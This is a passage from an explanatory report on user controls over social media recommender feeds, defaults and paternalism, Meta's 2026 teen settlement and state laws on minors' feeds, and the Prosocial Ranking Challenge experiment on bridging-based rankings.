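- Self-enhancement, which includes achievement, power and wealth.
- Openness to change, which includes independent thought and novelty.

To rank a post, the system multiplies its score on each value (0 to 6) by the user's weight for that value (−1 to 1) and adds up the results. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about nurses who raised money for a hospice scores 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, so its total is 5 + 1 = 6. An executive's boast scores 6 for achievement and 5 for power, so its total is 3 − 5 = −2. A weather forecast that expresses none of these values gets 0 and ranks between them. Posts that tie keep the order X gave them.

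In the first experiment, 141 American X users answered a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers then collected about 270 posts from each person's feed and made two lists of twenty posts each. One followed X's ranking, and the other ranked the posts by a single value that the person considered important. Participants saw the lists side by side without labels and chose the one with more content reflecting that value. Each person did this four times, with a different value each time.

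Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two people were right all four times, whereas guessing would have produced about nine. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised the caring feed 89.7% of the time, but the feed for independent actions only 62%. For respect, which the study defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others, they were right 47.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to understand, and that X's ranking already favours others, such as novelty, so promoting those values changes the feed less.

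In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. All of them saw 19 sliders, but the researchers randomly limited how many each person could move: one, two, three, four, five or all of them. Participants adjusted their feed until it suited them, then tried to recognise their own settings in four new pairs of lists. This time the results depended on how many sliders they had moved. If we assume that people who couldn't tell the lists apart guessed, we can also estimate how often they really saw a difference:

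| Feed | Correct choices | Trials in which people saw a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One value, taken from the survey | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider, set by the user | 72.6% | 45% |
| Several sliders, set by the user | 61.5% | 23% |

Accuracy dropped when people went from one slider to more than one, but didn't fall much further as they used more. This comparison is exploratory, since Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had planned to test for a steady decline and didn't find a reliable one. Still, people who move several sliders may often be unable to tell whether they have changed their feed.

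A careful mixture of values might suit a person better than a feed full of one value, even if the mixture is harder to identify, so this difficulty isn't necessarily a reason to offer fewer sliders. Showing users a few posts that each change moved up or down would help.

### Recognising a feed and benefiting from it

These experiments show that the settings have a visible effect, but not that they make people better off, because participants had to say which feed matched a value or their settings, not which feed they would rather read. A man who cares about personal security could easily recognise a feed ranked by that value if it were full of burglar alarms and advice about break-ins, but reading it might make him sleep worse.

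What people value differs from what they want to see in their feeds. Among the 47 people in the second experiment who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation between their survey answers and their settings averaged 0.39, so personal values account for only about 15% of the variation in the settings. The true link may be weaker, because everyone answered the survey just before using the sliders and may have tried to be consistent.

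Some people may also have chosen what they thought they ought to want, because they knew that researchers would see their choices. On average, participants' settings increased content about other people's welfare far more than content about status and success, while X's own ranking had emphasised pleasure and novelty most. The difference could instead mean that people would like a less self-centred feed.

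Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the order of posts in the new feeds and the order X had given them. This isn't enough to support their conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see, because shuffling the posts at random would also produce a correlation of about zero. People might like X's order and their own equally well.

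Each person used the system only once, so we don't know whether anyone would keep using such a feed. To find out whether the sliders help people, a designer would have to give them to some users and not others, and follow both groups for weeks.

### What a larger choice of values adds

Kolluri and colleagues asked whether people benefit from having many more values to choose from. They interviewed 12 people who used Alexandria on their own X feeds, first with one of six published lists of values and then with the full library. Several were frustrated with existing controls. One complained that X's "Not Interested" button had no lasting effect, because one misstep brought the same subject back. Many had never thought about which values they wanted in a feed until they saw the list. A woman who came across "Obedient" thought of videos by "trad wives", who promote traditional roles for married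 women, and decided she didn't want them.

Ten of the 12 participants preferred the full library, often because it had a value that matched what they meant. But everyone used it after practising with a shorter list, which may have made the full library seem better.

The team then ran an experiment with 257 people, giving 44 of them the full library and each of the others one of the six lists. Everyone had ten minutes to adjust their feed. People with the full library set weights for about half of the 78 values on average, or roughly one every 16 seconds. Even the least popular value, "Committing", was used by 32% of them. Most people wanted a few of the same things, such as more cheerful posts and less spam, but 48 of the 78 values were each used by fewer than half of the participants.

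Kolluri and colleagues argue that the larger library let people express their values more precisely. People who had a short list containing "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. The second group may have replaced it with more specific values such as tolerance or compassion, or they may have paid less attention to it because they had 77 other values to look at. The experiment didn't compare how satisfied the groups were with the results.

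The better evidence for a large library is that short lists leave out values people want. When people with a short list said which values were missing, they named something in the full library in 55 of 84 answers. Some people asked for values that even the full library lacked, such as queerness or building great wealth.

Having more options also takes more effort. In the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, some people with all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, while some who could move only two or five said that was too few. The groups didn't reliably differ in how hard they rated the task. Alexandria first shows five varied values, then suggests ten more that resemble the user's choices. This saves people from reading 78 definitions, but it gives whoever picks the first five some influence over which values users choose.

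### MySky, a feed with its settings on view

MySky applies these ideas to a working service. It is a feed on Bluesky, and one of its makers is Jonathan Stray, the lead author of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. He and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it to a wider audience in September 2026, in an article that names its authors as DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. A settings panel lets users change each stage of the ranking process:

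1. Sources. Users decide how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and subjects they have liked before, and popular posts. In the example the makers show, these get 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Raising one share lowers the others, so a person who wants 60% from accounts they follow has 40% left for everything else.
2. Ranking. MySky scores posts for predicted engagement and for constructiveness, and users set the weight of each. There is also a slider for politics, which is a control over a topic.
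3. Variety. Users can adjust the penalties for repeated authors and topics.

AT Protocol's *MySky* gives engagement and constructiveness a default weight of 0.5 each. These weights would rank B first among the newspaper's three posts, with a score of 0.65. If a user lowered the weight of constructiveness to 0.2 and left engagement alone, A would come first, with 0.47 to B's 0.44. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how the parts of the system affected its position.

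Alexandria and the 19 sliders can only reorder posts that X has already selected. MySky has a big advantage over both because its users can also change where the posts come from. If nobody a user follows writes about the bypass, she can make her feed draw more from popular posts across the network.

MySky users can change how much constructiveness counts in their feed, but not how it is defined. The classifier looks for qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity, respect and personal experience. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that angry posts can qualify, and that the aim is to favour conflict that helps people relate to each other across a difference. A tenant who thinks it is constructive to name a bad landlord may still find that the classifier rates the post low. The makers plan to let users describe their ideal feed in their own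 words, which could let them apply their own definition. They also publish the code, and Stray (2026) invites other builders to copy it in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*.

### How many people use such controls

MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by September. Bluesky as a whole had about a million in April, according to a figure quoted by Willison (2026), so about 6% of its users may see the feed on a given day. That is impressive for a new, independent project. But everyone starts with the default weights, so the 60,000 may include people who have never changed them.

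Good public figures on how many people change their settings are hard to find. The experiments can't provide them, because researchers paid participants to use the controls, and the second study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues required everyone to move at least one slider. Bluesky users are also unusual, since many chose a small network that advertises its custom feeds. The share of Facebook users who adjust anything could be much lower. In the Chinese study of practitioners and users, many people hadn't noticed the short explanations beside the items.

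People who choose their own feed don't always want one based on values. The most-liked custom feed on Bluesky, with over 50,000 likes, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else those people liked, according to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*. This is close to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s. People may simply enjoy it, and users should be able to choose a feed for that reason.

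Behaviour is still hard to interpret when people build feeds for themselves. In *A Bluesky feed for one*, Wiggins (2026) describes training a model on his own past likes and then learning that likes are often social gestures. He knew why he had liked each post, but the model's training data didn't include those reasons.

A platform that advertises its controls should publish the share of users who have changed a setting and the share who still use that setting a month later. If only 3% of users ever open the settings panel, the other 97% depend on the default settings.

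### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

A control is of little use if the system soon returns to its old recommendations. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps recommending content about the illness. If this person asks the platform to stop, then two weeks later watches two videos on the subject because a colleague sent the links, the platform has to decide whether to follow the request or the more recent viewing.

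Many systems would treat her request as one more signal. Suppose it counts as −4 and loses half its strength each week, while each video she finishes counts as +1. After two weeks the request is worth −1, so the two videos bring the total to +1 and videos about the illness return to her feed. She never changed her mind, and she cannot tell why her request stopped working.

Meta appears to use a similar approach. Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner, and gives extra weight to a newly added interest only for a limited time (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). A time limit makes sense for added interests. If someone asks for woodworking and then scrolls past every woodworking video for a month, the request was probably a mistake.

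Removing a topic is different, because the feed stops showing it and so collects no new evidence of whether the user would want it there. Any later views come from links and searches, where the user chose a specific item for a specific reason. Someone who watches a video a colleague sent may not want more like it in their feed.

Trattner distinguishes between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. He argues that a pause or exclusion should last for its stated time unless the user changes it, while "show less" can adapt to behaviour as long as people know that it will. This seems right, because an instruction is direct evidence of what someone wants from the feed, and following it respects their right to decide for themselves.

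People can also give instructions in a bad mood. A fan who blocks football from his feed after a painful defeat may have forgotten the block by the next season. If he searches for match reports several times, the platform could ask once whether he wants football back. It shouldn't restore football without asking, or ask so often that he gives in.

The scope of an instruction matters as well as its length. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos may still want flood warnings from the local newspaper. Trattner suggests that the platform should show how it has interpreted the request, let the person correct it, and leave the accounts they follow alone. It should also say what it will show instead, since the person may not like the new subjects any better.

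### Agents that recommend on a user's behalf

Lazar and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language-model agents could recommend content on a user's behalf. The user would tell an agent what they care about, and the agent would search for suitable posts and choose among them. Ideally, it would serve the user's interests rather than the platform's.

An agent that users talk to could overcome some of the limits of sliders. It could follow a request to show posts about achievement only if the posts are humble, or ask what the person means by humble. It could also explain its choices and apply the same preferences to several services. People who would never set 78 weights might be willing to talk to an agent for a few minutes.

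The greatest obstacle is access to posts. An agent that sees only what X has already selected has the same limitation as Alexandria. An agent on an open network can search everything, but continuously collecting, analysing and indexing every public post on MySky's network costs thousands of dollars a month, according to AT Protocol. Many agents could share an index, and simpler systems cost far less. The popular feed based on shared likes costs about $30 a month to run, according to Willison.

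Personal judgments are also harder to reuse across users than standard ones. A classifier can score a post for tolerance once, and the recommender can use that score for everybody. If 1,000 people each have their own written instructions and 270 candidate posts, their agents have to make 270,000 separate judgments. Falling prices for language models will help, and an agent could first narrow down the posts with a filter that takes less compute.

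An agent may also not follow its instructions faithfully. When Ghasemian and colleagues told models to demote conspiratorial and extreme videos, the models often failed to do so. Users would see only the posts the agent picked, so they would rarely notice what it had wrongly left out. To check for such mistakes, they could occasionally ask to see a random sample of rejected posts.

Finally, an agent moves power from the platform to whoever runs the agent. A company that runs agents would learn what its users fear and hope for, and could earn money by favouring some sources over others. People would be safer if they could inspect their agent's instructions and take them to a competitor, or run the agent on their own computer. The proposal is promising enough to test, but if one company ran most people's agents, its users would have little more control than they have now.

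### What individual settings can't change

Letting users control their own feeds doesn't change what other people see. Suppose someone posts a family's address and urges people to attack their house. If 9,990 of the town's 10,000 users have set their feeds to show fewer violent posts, the other ten can still read the post. Changing the family's own settings wouldn't protect them, and would make them less likely to find out about the threat.

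Value settings can also divide readers, as separate feeds can. Supporters of the bypass might turn up achievement and wealth, while opponents turn up protecting nature. Both Kolluri and colleagues and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry about this kind of bubble. The risk may be greater with values than with topics, because a person can agree to read about the bypass and still filter out most of the arguments against their view.

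Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much the amount of a value in one user's feed can differ from what other users see. For example, if 90% of users get between two and twelve posts about protecting nature in every 50, the platform might not let anyone go below two. This would stop one person from removing a value from their feed entirely. But if most users turned the value down, the limit would fall too. A fixed minimum would avoid that, but the platform would then have to decide how much of each value everyone ought to see.

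## Setting defaults and protections

However many controls a platform offers, it still has to choose defaults, the settings that determine what people see until they change them. Many people never do, because they don't know the settings exist, don't get round to it, or assume the company chose the defaults for a good reason.

Defaults can matter even when changing them takes one click. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% remained donors. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. The non-donor default therefore left many people with a result they probably would not have picked themselves.

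One of the few published figures for recommenders comes from Meta, which announced in April 2025 that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions on their accounts. But these teenagers needed a parent's permission to relax the restrictions, so the figure doesn't show how many were happy with them.

### When a designer may override a user

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. But he allowed a bystander to pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

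Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are uninformed or not fully voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides even an informed, voluntary choice. Its defenders point out that some mistakes ruin lives. Its critics reply that people usually know their own lives better than anyone else, and that a company that earns money from their attention is especially hard to trust to protect them.

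The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that defaults can avoid much of this dispute. They reason that since some default is unavoidable, designers should pick one that helps people and make it easy to change. Critics object that defaults work best on people who aren't thinking about them, so using them hardly respects people's choices. This objection is much weaker if the platform tells people what it has chosen and puts the setting where they will see it.

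It also matters whether the designer is overriding what people do or what they have asked for. Suppose a man watches cooking videos until two in the morning on most weeknights. If the app stops autoplay at midnight and asks whether he wants to continue, it interrupts a habit without rejecting any request. He may work late shifts and have nowhere to be in the morning. If he says yes, the app should let him keep watching. Locking him out would be hard paternalism, and he can see the harm and mostly avoid it.

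A user might ask a video app to stop him at midnight, then want another video when midnight comes. The app has to follow either his earlier instruction or his present one. It could let him cancel the limit at any time but apply the change from the next day. He would still control the limit, and it would still apply on the night he needed it.

A woman recovering from an eating disorder faces a more serious risk. If she asks for dieting videos, as the person in the earlier example did, her illness may be influencing the request, which gives a soft paternalist some reason to intervene. But the platform can usually only guess about her health. She may also want to hear how other people recovered, and a crude filter could mistake their stories for diet advice.

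Without diagnosing her, the platform can avoid recommending long runs of dieting videos to anyone who hasn't asked for them, and let her exclude the subject for as long as she wants. It should refuse an explicit request only on much stronger evidence, such as her having told the platform about her illness and asked for protection. Even then, it should explain the refusal and let her challenge it.

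People can also go without a protection because a company is still testing it. Bell (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* that US senators questioned TikTok about a test that withheld a safety feature of its algorithm. A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly in the test, though that doesn't establish that the feature would have prevented the death. An A/B test is a normal way to find out whether a feature works, but it is much harder to justify if the company already has good reason to think the feature protects people in danger.

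Paternalism is easiest to justify for children. Few people think it is disrespectful to give a 13-year-old a bedtime, and platforms can reasonably set firmer limits for children than for adults. These limits should loosen with age, because a 17-year-old will soon have to manage without them.

Parents usually have a better claim than a company to set protections for their children, but some would make harmful choices. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, may depend on videos the parents would block. Letting parents limit hours of use is therefore less risky than letting them choose subjects or see what their child watches.

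### Choosing a default

A designer can compare possible defaults by asking three questions:

1. Who will be harmed if this default is wrong for them, and how badly?
2. How easily can those people leave it? They have to notice the setting, find it and be allowed to change it.
3. Would people endorse the default on reflection, ideally after trying the alternative?

Suppose the regional newspaper's app can play videos one after another. It has 10,000 viewers, who all try autoplay on and off for two weeks each. Afterwards, 6,000 prefer it on and 4,000 prefer it off. With invented figures for the rest, the two defaults compare like this:

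| Default | People it doesn't suit | Share of them who never change it | People left with the wrong setting | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 | 20 minutes of sleep a night |
| Off | 6,000 | 50% | 3,000 | One tap after each video |

"Off" is the better default for autoplay, even though more people would vote for "on". It leaves fewer people with the wrong setting and harms each of them less. People also notice this default more easily, because the video stops and they have to do something. For flood warnings, "on" is the better default by the same criteria, because missing a warning could be much worse than losing a few seconds to an unwanted one.

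The second question matters most for children, because designers of protections for them often deliberately make the defaults hard to opt out of. If children can't opt out of a mistaken default, designers need better evidence that the default they choose is right.

The third question is difficult to answer with a simple survey because people get used to what they have and may approve of either setting after a year. The newspaper could give new viewers different defaults at random, let everyone try the alternative, and then ask them to choose with neither option preselected, as Johnson and Goldstein did with their third group.

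### How much control teenagers have

A bad default would do less harm if teenagers could easily reshape their feeds. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* describes a review of whether they can. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the school, wrote the review for the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology and examined the five platforms most popular with teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook.

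Moy identified nine common types of control, which vary widely between platforms. Most of the platforms let users intervene directly in personalisation, but he considers the controls quite limited. Outsiders also know little about how platforms label content or how much the controls change a feed. If a girl blocks "dieting" and the platform labels most diet videos "wellness", the block will hide few of them.

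The review surveys the available controls but doesn't measure how many teenagers use them or whether their feeds improve. Other research suggests teenagers may have trouble using them. In *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, Priyadarshini (2026) reports on a study that tested 86 child safety features and found more than half broken, buried or missing. In an older Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube users in general, many participants had tried to steer their recommendations by trial and error, with limited success.

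### What Meta agreed to in 2026

In August 2026, Meta settled a major case about young people's use of Facebook and Instagram. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the states' allegations into three kinds: that Meta made deceptive statements about the risks of its platforms, used features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. The California Attorney General's Office also alleged that compulsive use had damaged young people's mental and physical health.

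According to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), the trial covered consumer-protection claims by four states and children's privacy claims by 29. The parties settled in the trial's second week, before a verdict on any of the claims.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas settled separately. A federal judge signed a consent judgment that lets the court enforce the main agreement. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the order is dated 26 August and gives Meta six months from then to make the product changes. Most of the terms last ten years, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

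The terms apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. Some of them change what happens if a teenager does nothing, while others only add an option:

| Feature | Default for teenagers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across both apps | The teenager, with a parent's permission |
| Most notifications, 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays | Muted | A supervising parent |
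| Numbers of likes | Hidden | A supervising parent |
| Personalised feed | On | The teenager or a parent |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager or a parent |

The apps will also block teenagers from their feeds by default between midnight and 6 a.m. Prompts will appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the muting, so teenagers can still reach friends and family. Meta also has to block extreme makeup filters and get better at finding users who lie about their age.

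The agreement therefore does more to limit how long teenagers spend on the apps than to change how the feed chooses posts. If a teenager and their parents do nothing, the two-hour limit will apply but the personalised feed will stay on. Meta has promised to remind teenagers periodically that they can switch, which may help. Data on how many do so would be useful.

Instagram is due to introduce the alternative feed in December 2026, with further protections in 2027. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that it will be a chronological feed of the accounts the teenager follows. Parents who supervise an account can make it the default. Teenagers who choose it themselves can still open the algorithmic feed.

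Meta puts the total payment, including the Texas settlement, at about $18 billion over ten years. Roughly $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok introducing a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each paying a matching amount. Meta argues that restricted teenagers will otherwise move to another app. That is plausible, but Calvert points out that the same changes by its rivals would also protect Meta from a competitive disadvantage.

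In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomes the settlement but argues that the underlying data practices still need attention. EPIC adds that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

### Laws that restrict minors' feeds

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act reverses the default that the settlement leaves in place. Platforms may not give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", or send them notifications at night, without verifiable parental consent. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* gives the law's effective date as 25 January 2027. The law applies to platforms where personalised feeds account for at least 20% of users' interactions, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict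 Addictive Social Media Features* (2026).

Under both the settlement and the New York law, a teenager can end up with either kind of feed. But people tend to keep the default, which is the personalised feed under the settlement and the non-personalised feed under the law.

California has two relevant laws. SB 976, from 2024, resembles New York's and requires parental consent for personalised feeds. AB 1709 is newer and stricter. Sunny K S, in *Can Teens Keep Instagram Without the Algorithm?*, explains that platforms must switch off features such as personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16, or delete their accounts. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

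| Measure | Age | Personalised feed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta settlement | Under 18 | On unless the teenager or a parent switches it off | In force, with changes arriving in stages |
| SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | Off unless a parent consents | Due on 25 January 2027, under challenge |
| SB 976 | Under 18 | Off unless a parent consents | Feed rule survived an appeal in September 2025 |
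| AB 1709 | Under 16 | Off | Due on 1 January 2027, under challenge |

NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued over SB 976 in November 2024, as Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) reports. In November 2026 it asked a federal judge to block New York's rules, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging AB 1709 themselves.

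### Free speech and age checks

In *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, Dickerson (2026) reports NetChoice's argument that New York's law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The general argument is that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper, and that teenagers have a right to receive what others publish. Supporters of such laws can reply that teenagers may still follow any account, so the state is regulating how posts are delivered, not their content.

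In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed by its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A feed built around chosen values might therefore have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than one that only maximises watch time.

Whether a protection comes from a law or a settlement also matters. In the SB 976 appeal, the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, but Meta agreed to do much the same thing in the settlement. Calvert says critics accuse states of using litigation to obtain changes they could never legislate. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, Calvert (2026) also calls the newer California law, AB 1709, deeply flawed and wants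 the courts to block it.

Age checks affect adults too, because a platform can't identify the minors without checking everyone else. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) reports that New York will accept government identification, an image or video, or a cross-check of email and phone numbers. The rules don't require a particular technology. Each method is judged on its accuracy, reliability and protection of privacy, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

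Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and misclassifies 5% of each group. It will treat 5,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. Those adults must then accept a child's settings or provide more evidence of their age, which is a real problem for someone who needs to stay anonymous, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Meta wants app stores to verify ages and pass the information on. Fewer companies could then hold identity documents, but a few app stores would be responsible for checking almost everyone's age.

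Legislators could instead regulate the quality of the default. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that would require platforms to follow users' stated preferences. It also recommends defaults that give users long-term value. Such a rule could protect adults as well as children without requiring platforms to ask anyone's age, but regulators would find compliance much harder to check than with a ban.

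Platforms could also do fewer age checks by giving everyone a non-personalised feed by default and asking for proof of age only from people who want to change it. Adults who were content with that feed would never have to identify themselves. But many others would keep it out of inertia, even though a good personalised feed would serve some of them better.

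## Testing the effects on people

Once the regional newspaper has chosen its ranking, controls and defaults, it still has to find out whether more constructive posts make readers think better of the people they disagree with. To do this, it has to measure changes in its readers as well as in the feed. Teams usually start with cheap tests that put nobody at risk and work up to long experiments on real feeds.

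### From old records to real feeds

The first test uses records the platform already has. Engineers apply the new ranking to last month's posts and estimate how readers would have reacted. This lets them discard a dozen bad ideas in a day. But the records contain reactions only to posts that the old ranking showed people. If that ranking put a calm post about the bypass too low for anyone to see, the engineers have to guess how readers would have reacted.

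Simulations can wrongly predict how a change will affect people. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch from a platform's own ranking to a chronological feed. The simulation counts someone as following an account only if they retweeted it in the previous month, which leaves out followers who only read its posts. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months. When Meta switched some of its users to a chronological feed in 2020, their engagement fell.

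The next step is a small randomised trial, often on a mock site. Researchers assign people to feeds by chance, so the groups should differ only in what they see. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes one with about 1,500 participants, in which simple changes to how a feed sampled and ranked posts affected what people came to believe. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies on a simulated platform with 7,295 people in total. Such trials are good at isolating a cause, but people may react differently to their own friends' posts over several months. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, for instance, participants spent about seven minutes reading strangers' posts.

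Field experiments change the feeds that people really use, through either a platform's A/B test or a browser extension. In a short experiment, researchers can mistake novelty for a lasting effect and miss harm that builds up slowly, but a long experiment loses participants. People also influence each other, which complicates experiments of either length. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out that changing a feed also alters how people interact. If a calmer feed leads a woman to post fewer insults, her brother in the control group sees fewer insults too. The two groups then look more alike, and the experiment underestimates the effect.

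### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The researchers chose three of the rankings through a competition judged by academics and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a US presidential election. The main sample was 9,386 people.

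Participants installed a browser extension, which sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and sent the list back. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so slower loading couldn't explain any difference between the groups. Each ranking group had about 1,400 people, and the control group had about twice as many.

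The table shows what each ranking did and how its group compared with the control group, in standard deviations (SD). An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect:

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
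| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
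| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |

A typical post chosen for Challenging Stereotypes would be about a well-known conservative supporting a Democratic politician. Add News took half of its stories from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left- and right-leaning ones, then matched them to what each person usually read.

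The researchers dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. They didn't systematically check the language model that predicted approval for Diverse Approval, so that ranking's weak result may reflect a poor measure. It is not strong evidence against bridging based on people's real reactions.

With all five rankings combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they felt having friends from each. The gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, from an average of about 40. According to Stray and colleagues, this gap has grown by 0.6 points a year over the long term in the United States, so the reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth.

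Participants' reports of their experience on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Participants were asked, for example, whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change detectably.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. The changes in minutes are small because participants used their computers to visit Facebook for only about six minutes a day, Reddit for two and X for three. A company that relied on advertising would care a great deal about losing 7% of people's time.

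### How far to trust the results

Some of the published averages for time spent may cover only two of the five rankings, because the paper's supplement gives almost exactly the same numbers for the two Uprank Bridging groups alone. A simple average of all five results would be about −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. If the published averages are a mistake, the increase on X was less than half as large as reported. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute even though the average rose, so a platform should look at the result for the ranking it plans to use.

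The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. The plan registered before the experiment began listed ten primary outcomes (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). If the rankings affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. Three passed, which would be unlikely by luck alone. But the paper doesn't correct for the number of outcomes, and one common correction would require results that arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. By the published figures, a fall in polarisation this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and a worsening of user experience this large about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that the rankings made the platforms slightly less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

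The evidence for the 1.5-point narrowing of the gap is weaker still, because it isn't statistically significant even at the 5% level when tested on its own. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a narrowing of about three points.

The researchers announced in advance that they would combine the five rankings, so the good result wasn't their reason for choosing this method. Combining them tests whether rankings of this kind reduce polarisation on average. But no platform can adopt an average of five rankings, and the experiment was too small to establish which was best. All five results were in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging.

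Many people also left the study. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025, although the plan had allowed for up to 12,000. People in the treated and control groups answered at about the same rate, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. If the new rankings drove away people who hated the added posts, while people left the control group out of boredom, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The rankings that added posts had also been running on Facebook for less than three months when the last survey began, so "six months" overstates how long people had seen them there.

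About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. All participants used Chrome on a computer and reported doing at least 30% of their social media browsing there. The results may not hold for people who only use their phones, and the sample included nobody from outside the United States.

### What an average can hide

An average effect can be near zero even when some people gain and others lose. In the Challenge, news knowledge seemed not to change on average (−0.024 SD), but it fell by 0.147 SD among Republicans and people who leaned Republican. It rose by about 0.047 SD among Democrats, though that rise could be chance. Weighted by group size, these changes almost cancel out.

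The paper reports eight survey outcomes split by party, race and sex. With 24 comparisons, about one would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance even if the groups didn't differ. The difference between the parties in news knowledge would remain significant even after a strict correction for 24 comparisons. Nobody knows what caused it, and the knowledge test only asked people to judge whether five headlines were true. Still, a team that wanted to inform everyone should investigate the difference before launching any of these rankings.

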